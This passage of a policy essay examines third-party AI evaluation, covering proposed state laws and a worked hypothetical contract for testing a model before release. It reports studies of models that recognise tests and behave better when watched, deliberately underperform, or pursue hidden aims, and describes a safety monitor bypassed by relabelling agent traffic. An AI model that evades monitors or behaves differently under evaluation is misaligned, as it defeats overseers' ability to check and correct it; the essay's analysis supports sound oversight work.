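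Companies would also reward a regulator that quietly accepted less safety. As in the condition for honest auditing, the deterrent is the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss. Here that means the chance that the government withdraws a lenient regulator's licence, multiplied by the harm to a developer of losing its regulator.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by measuring results. This is workable for common harms, such as errors in medical images, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon make more errors. But the government would have almost nothing to measure for a catastrophe that might happen once in decades. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and they would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without. The US Department of Energy had the same difficulty when it tried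 to supervise its contractors' self-checking with too few experts.

### The California and Illinois bills

Two California bills would have given private assessors a legal role. Neither became law in 2025, the first year of the legislature's two-year session, and lawmakers could still amend both in 2026.

The spring 2025 version of SB 813 came closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The state attorney general would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. An applicant would have to submit a plan for managing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control. A designated body would certify models, withdraw certificates from those that did not meet its requirements, and report annually to the attorney general and the legislature. The attorney general could revoke its designation, for example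 if its plan was materially misleading.

Certification was voluntary, so the bill rewarded it by letting a developer sued for personal injury or property damage use the certificate as an affirmative defence. If the court accepted the defence, the developer could avoid liability even if the plaintiff proved her claim. This would have given developers a strong reason to let assessors in, but it would also have made a bad assessment more harmful, because an injured person might lose her claim when an organisation chosen by the developer had certified the model. If the state revoked that organisation's designation, the developer would lose mainly this defence, which it could recover by having another organisation certify the model.

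The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2027. From that date, anyone carrying out an AI audit required by state law would first have to enrol and pay a fee. The public could report misconduct to the agency, which could pass reports to other state bodies for enforcement. The bill would also restrict auditors from taking jobs at companies they had recently audited.

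A register lets a developer or a court look up who claims to be an auditor, and gives people a place to send complaints. It offers little assurance that an auditor could recognise a deceptive model. The bill also applied only to audits required by some other law, so it would not have covered a voluntary pilot like Transluce's.

Under Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, large frontier developers must "retain a third party" every year for an independent check of their compliance with one section of the act. That section also requires them to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks.

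Because the duty is annual, a developer cannot stop inviting assessors after a bad year. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor it must "retain", as factories did under Gujarat's old system. And an auditor who checks compliance with the section can confirm that the developer has published its framework without showing that its safeguards work. The METR employee at Anthropic, by contrast, was looking for weaknesses in the safeguards.

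The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring that job. Companies that sign it must have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act that underlies the code is legally binding.

Charnock and colleagues cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, as a precedent for onsite review. It requires nuclear plants to give the commission's resident inspectors, who work for the government, free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Employees may not warn others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A plant that keeps inspectors out risks its operating licence.

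## Writing a statement of work for AI evaluation: a worked example

Governments already buy AI evaluation under contract. According to SecureBio (2026), the European Commission's AI Office chose a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI in February 2026 for the part of its tender on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio is a member of the consortium and will develop the biological tests.

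The contract below is a hypothetical example. A government agency pays an evaluator $1 million to test a new model, M, before its developer releases it. The developer owns M but is not a party to the contract, so the draft assumes that a separate agreement or a law requires it to cooperate.

The most relevant published standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. According to SecureBio, which helped to write it, AEF-1 mainly covers sufficient access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. These are mostly conditions for doing the work, so the contract needs separate terms to address whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

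### Scope and access

> 1. Scope. The Evaluator shall determine whether M (a) gives an unskilled person substantial help in breaking into a company's network, or (b) acts outside its instructions and conceals doing so. The Evaluator shall test M both as the Developer intends to release it and without safeguards. The Evaluator shall spend one fifth of its hours on risks it chooses.

Test records would show whether the evaluator covered both questions and both configurations. "Substantial help" is not verifiable, because honest experts could disagree about it. An evaluator that wanted a reassuring result could pick tasks that M does badly and truthfully report that M helped little. A better statement of work would specify a comparison, such as how far novices get into a practice network with M and without it.

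The statement of work includes free hours because a precise scope can leave out the main danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Timesheets can show that the evaluator worked the free hours, but not whether it used them well.

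> 2. Access. For at least 20 working days, the Evaluator shall have access to M, versions of M saved during its training, and M's reasoning records. The Evaluator shall report every request the Developer refuses and how each refusal affects the Evaluator's conclusions.

The agency can easily verify this clause from dates and account permissions, but the evaluator can't fulfil it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio's disclosure noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator could accept four days, mention the shortage in its report and still collect its fee.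 The agency should therefore pay in full only if the evaluator had the full period or promptly told officials that it would get less.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only send the model questions, without access to its internal workings or training data. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, but the result supports asking for more than the ability to question the model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the final version will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. For code and infrastructure, the contract could give evaluators the same access as an employee who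 studies similar questions, a benchmark METR proposed in October 2026.

Access to staff is harder to secure. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. OpenAI told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while two of them said they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. A clause against retaliation would often lead to the same kind of dispute over the employer's motive.

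### Deliverables and metrics

> 3. Deliverables. The Evaluator shall deliver a test plan before it receives M. It shall also deliver a record of every test run and a report that answers both questions in clause 1 with a stated level of confidence.

The agency can check that it has received each of these. The early plan makes it harder to choose tests after seeing the results, and the full record makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing run.

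Published model reports often omit details that readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. A contract could require a report to meet every applicable criterion, and an official could check that it does, but a report can meet them all and still describe a poor test.

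> 4. Metrics. The Evaluator shall complete at least 500 test runs on each question and deliver its report within 25 working days of receiving M.

Both targets are easy to verify but weak. The evaluator could reach 500 by running ten easy tasks 50 times each. If much of the fee depended on these numbers, the evaluator would also shift effort away from harder work that nobody counts, as happened with the bonus for visible projects in the Y-12 example. A small deduction for lateness is reasonable, but the larger payments should depend on whether the evaluator can find faults.

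### Planted failures

> 5. Audit. The Agency's auditor shall give the Evaluator 28 models, 14 of which contain a planted failure. The Evaluator shall identify all 14 and wrongly flag no more than one of the others.

A planted failure is a fault that the auditor deliberately introduces and can recognise. Airport authorities do this when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. Here the auditor might train a model to report a failed task as a success whenever a check seems unlikely. The clean models are needed because an evaluator could otherwise get a perfect score by flagging everything.

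Suppose an evaluator finds each fault with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all of n faults is pⁿ. If p is 80 per cent, the chance of finding 14 out of 14 is 4.4 per cent and the chance of finding 13 out of 13 is 5.5 per cent. So 14 out of 14 is the smallest perfect score that rejects a detection rate of 80 per cent or lower at the 5 per cent level. To reject 90 per cent or lower, the evaluator must find 29 out of 29, which would happen 4.7 per cent of the time if p were 90 per cent.

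A perfect score is a harsh requirement. An evaluator that finds 95 per cent of faults would miss at least one of 14 faults about half the time, and at least one of 29 about 77 per cent of the time. With a larger sample, the agency can allow some misses.

| Planted failures | Must find | Detection rate rejected at the 5% level | Chance that a 95% evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 80% or lower | 49% |
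| 29 | 29 | 90% or lower | 23% |
| 50 | 45 | 80% or lower | 96% |

The last row is fairer to a good evaluator, but 50 altered models would be expensive. The auditor could save money by adding invented records of misbehaviour to the transcripts that the evaluator reads. That tests whether the staff notice misbehaviour, but not whether their tests would provoke it. The faults also have to differ, since finding 14 copies of the same fault is little better than finding it once.

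The result is verifiable if the auditor seals the answers beforehand, but the evaluator could still assign its best people to the audit and its newest people to M. The auditor should therefore mix planted cases into ordinary work where it can. It should also keep them away from anyone who might pass them on, since the guards at Y-12 got the test and the answers a day early.

### What a passing score leaves out

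An evaluator may be good at finding planted faults because it knows what auditors tend to plant. Suppose half of real faults resemble the planted ones, and the evaluator finds 95 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the rest. It would have a 96 per cent chance of passing the version of the audit with 50 planted faults, but would find only about 58 per cent of real faults.

Evidence suggests that unfamiliar faults are hard to catch. In "Auditing Games for Sandbagging" (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones were hiding their abilities. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", which was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

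"Measuring What Matters" (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A contract can require error bars, but error bars do not show that a benchmark measures the danger it is meant to.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models correctly refused over 90 per cent. If each rewording of a question were an independent attempt, a user who tried three versions would get at least one answer 71 per cent of the time from the first model and 27 per cent of the time from one that refused 90 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an answer may be useless to the person who gets it. The refusal rate is therefore a fairly poor measure of how many dangerous users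 a safeguard would stop.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of tests and ordinary conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of o3's training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to over 20 per cent. The o3 figures include only what the model wrote, so it could have recognised tests more often.

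In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

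Suppose M would misbehave in one real task in 100. If it could not recognise tests, an evaluator who ran 300 realistic ones would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in all of those, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, even though the evaluator had run every test the contract required.

Testing is still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for very long-term goals. An agency can use such evidence to compare models and find particular faults, but it should not pay for a certificate that M is safe, because nobody can yet establish whether the certificate is correct.

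### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

> 6. Disclosure. The Evaluator shall publish its report within 30 days. The Developer may request the removal of trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but not of unfavourable findings. The Evaluator shall state whether any removal materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio's practices under AEF-1 include similar rules. Publication rights otherwise vary with the developer's policy. Anthropic reportedly sorts evaluators into three tiers. METR, in the top tier, can publish without a veto, while organisations in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need approval first, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A government contract could give every evaluator the right to publish without a veto, provided the developer's access agreement does not take it away.

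The publication date and the list of removals can be verified, but the reason for a removal often can't be. An evaluator could also comply while putting its worst finding on page 180, so the agency can ask for a first page that lists every result that counts against release. Some secrecy is legitimate, since publishing a method that defeats M's safeguards would help attackers. A summary from UK AISI describes a Canadian proposal to state an evaluation's purpose and method clearly while withholding sensitive data.

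> 7. Conflicts of interest. The Evaluator shall disclose all money, free computing and close personal ties that connect it or its staff with any AI developer. No payment shall depend on whether the findings favour M. The Evaluator's staff shall not work for the Developer for one year after the contract ends.

A government fee does not remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back by the developer, which, unlike payments and job changes, leaves no record. METR has disclosed that free access to products and work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. An evaluator could make a disclosure like this without changing anything else, but readers would at least know about the ties.

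A complete ban on ties to AI developers would probably leave the agency without bidders. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes outside verification of AI, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The agency could more realistically exclude bidders with large commercial ties. Accenture, which Anthropic announced in September as an embedded evaluator, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. Under this draft, Accenture would have to disclose that relationship, and the agency could refuse its bid.

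### Incidents, changes to the model and remedies

> 8. Incidents. Before each test, the Evaluator shall confirm that M can reach only the systems on an agreed list. If M reaches any other system, the Evaluator shall stop the test and notify that system's owner and the Agency within 24 hours of the event.

The deadline runs from the event rather than its discovery, because otherwise an evaluator that never looked at its network traffic could never be late. Computer logs can usually verify when the event happened. The deadline is shorter than the two days developers have under the EU code to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An evaluator could meet the deadline by sending a vague warning, so the clause should also list what the owner needs to know, starting with which data M copied.

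The agency should add breaches of the evaluator's own systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds an unreleased model without safeguards is an attractive target.

> 9. Retesting. If the Developer changes M, its tools or its safeguards after testing begins, the Evaluator shall repeat the affected tests with new questions before release.

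SecureBio had access to several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". An evaluator in that position may not be able to check whether the public gets the same version. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file and changes if the file does, would make that check possible. The developer would give the agency the hash of the tested model and its settings, and an inspector would recompute it from the files on the release servers.

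Agreeing on which tests a change affects is harder. An evaluator could save work by calling a change minor, or repeat only tests that M has already passed. Requiring a short set of new tests, chosen by the agency, after every change would limit that discretion. It would also add cost and delay to small improvements, including security fixes, so the contract needs an exception that allows urgent repairs to be tested afterwards.

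> 10. Remedies. The Agency shall hold back $300,000 of the fee for one year. The Evaluator shall forfeit this sum if it invented a result, omitted a test run or failed the audit in clause 5. The Agency may also require the Evaluator to repeat defective work free of charge or end the contract.

Officials can verify these grounds from records and sealed answers. Making the evaluator pay for any harm M later causes would work less well, because the developer and users also influence that harm, and a careful evaluator might owe far more than it owns. Even METR, which reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, could not pay for a disaster costing billions. An evaluator worried about losing its fee can still protect itself by giving every answer with low confidence. Officials can reject a report that answers nothing, but they cannot prove that the evaluator knew more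 than it wrote.

> 11. Handover. When the contract ends, the Evaluator shall give its successor the test questions, software and records. The successor shall repeat ten tests chosen by the Agency, and the Evaluator shall help until the results agree within a stated margin.

Without the repeat tests, an evaluator could deliver every file but not the knowledge needed to use them. The margin makes it possible to verify success. The agency also has to buy rights to the questions at the start, because an evaluator that sells the same private tests to other clients will not want to give them to a rival. The developer's agreement must also give the successor access.

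### Who may stop the release

The draft does not let the evaluator stop the developer from releasing M. Developers normally make that decision themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged the evidence.

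The agency could not solve this by adding a clause to the evaluator's contract, because the developer has not signed that contract and would be bound to wait only if it consented or a law required it. Whoever makes the decision must also consider more than the test results and weigh a possible disaster against the model's benefits, including the use of its hacking skills for defence. No policy yet sets an acceptable level of risk. A private company that made this decision for the government would be exercising the kind of discretion that OFPP reserves for officials.

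The power would also distort the evaluator's work. If a month's delay cost the developer $300 million, a non-profit with a $1 million contract would face heavy pressure to clear M, while one that feared blame for an accident might block everything. Some automatic rules create the same problem less visibly. If a pause began whenever the evaluator reported low confidence, the evaluator would control the pause through its choice of words.

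A law could instead let the evaluator recommend a pause and require a named official to decide within, say, five working days and publish reasons. The official would need staff who understood the tests well enough to reject the recommendation. Supporters of evaluator control can reply that many agencies lack such staff and that officials face political pressure. That is a serious problem, but giving the decision to a contractor would not remove it, because the same officials would choose the contractor and could decline to renew its contract.

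### When the contractor runs the system

Suppose the agency instead hires a company to run an AI system that answers questions about welfare benefits and can update a claimant's record. The system handles 50,000 requests a day. Some of the draft needs little revision for this contract.

| Clause | In a contract to run the system |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, conflicts of interest | Carry over with few changes |
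| Incident reporting | Carries over, and must cover affected claimants |
| Metrics | Improve, because officials can sample real answers |
| Planted failures | Work for common errors if test claims look real |
| Scope | Fails as a complete list of situations |
| Retesting before release | Fails as the main check, because the system is already in use |
| Remedies | Weaken, because stopping the operator may stop the service |
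| Handover | Works only if a successor can run the same or an equivalent system |

Metrics improve because the work produces a stream of results. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, 50 people a day get bad advice. An official who checks 500 random answers a day will find about 15 errors in a month, enough to notice if the rate doubles. Planted claims with known answers can also measure the error rate, provided the operator cannot recognise them.

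Sampling is much less useful against a rare attack. If one person a year tricks the system into redirecting claimants' payments, a 1 per cent sample will almost certainly miss it. The operator needs a monitor that examines all the traffic, and the agency needs someone to try to get past it. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, it found that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. An operator with the same gap could truthfully report that it monitored 100 per cent of labelled traffic, even if other agent traffic went unmonitored.

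The scope clause fails because the evaluator had two questions to answer, but the operator must deal with whatever claimants bring. A claimant may mention suicide, or ask for money on behalf of a relative who is being abused. The contract can require the system to pass such cases to a trained person, but the operator decides how well the system recognises them. Testing before release is still worthwhile, but new rules and new kinds of fraud will keep creating situations that nobody tested.

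Ending the operator's contract could leave people without payments within days, while ending the evaluator's contract would delay a report. The agency therefore needs an older system or a second operator that it can switch to, and it has to pay for this backup before anything goes wrong.

### Specifications that go out of date

Critics can object that a contract this detailed will be obsolete within months. NIST has proposed a general standard for AI testing that doesn't prescribe particular methods, because they are changing so quickly. Even good tests can soon become too easy. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) noted that most tasks behind its original measure of AI capability took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already do many of them.

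The objection is right about test questions, scoring software and lists of attacks. These belong in an annex that the agency reviews every quarter and can change under the changes clause, with an adjustment to the fee. Most of the other terms should last longer. A rule that the evaluator must keep every test record does not go out of date when M improves, nor does a deadline for warning the victim of a break-in. The auditor can replace planted failures without changing the required score. These updates still cost money, and an agency without its own experts might approve whatever annex the evaluator proposes.

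### Teaching developers to pass

The other objection is that developers will learn from detailed terms how to pass the test without making their models safer. This is a real danger if the contract names the benchmark. A developer could train M on similar questions, perhaps without intending to cheat, and M's score would rise faster than its safety.

SecureBio uses several defences that a contract could require. It keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help to reveal whether its questions have leaked. It gives developers overall scores but not the solutions to its private tests, so developers cannot easily train a model on the questions it got wrong. Its terms also forbid developers to train on any part of its evaluations, though a breach would be hard to prove because a model could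 have learned similar material from other sources.

M usually runs on the developer's servers, so sending it a question can reveal the question to the developer. The access agreement should forbid the developer from keeping the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator should use the most valuable ones last. The risks the contract covers and the rules of the audit can be public while the questions and planted faults stay secret. Most of the other clauses, such as those giving the evaluator 20 days or barring its staff from joining the developer for a year, contain nothing a developer could use to train a model to pass.
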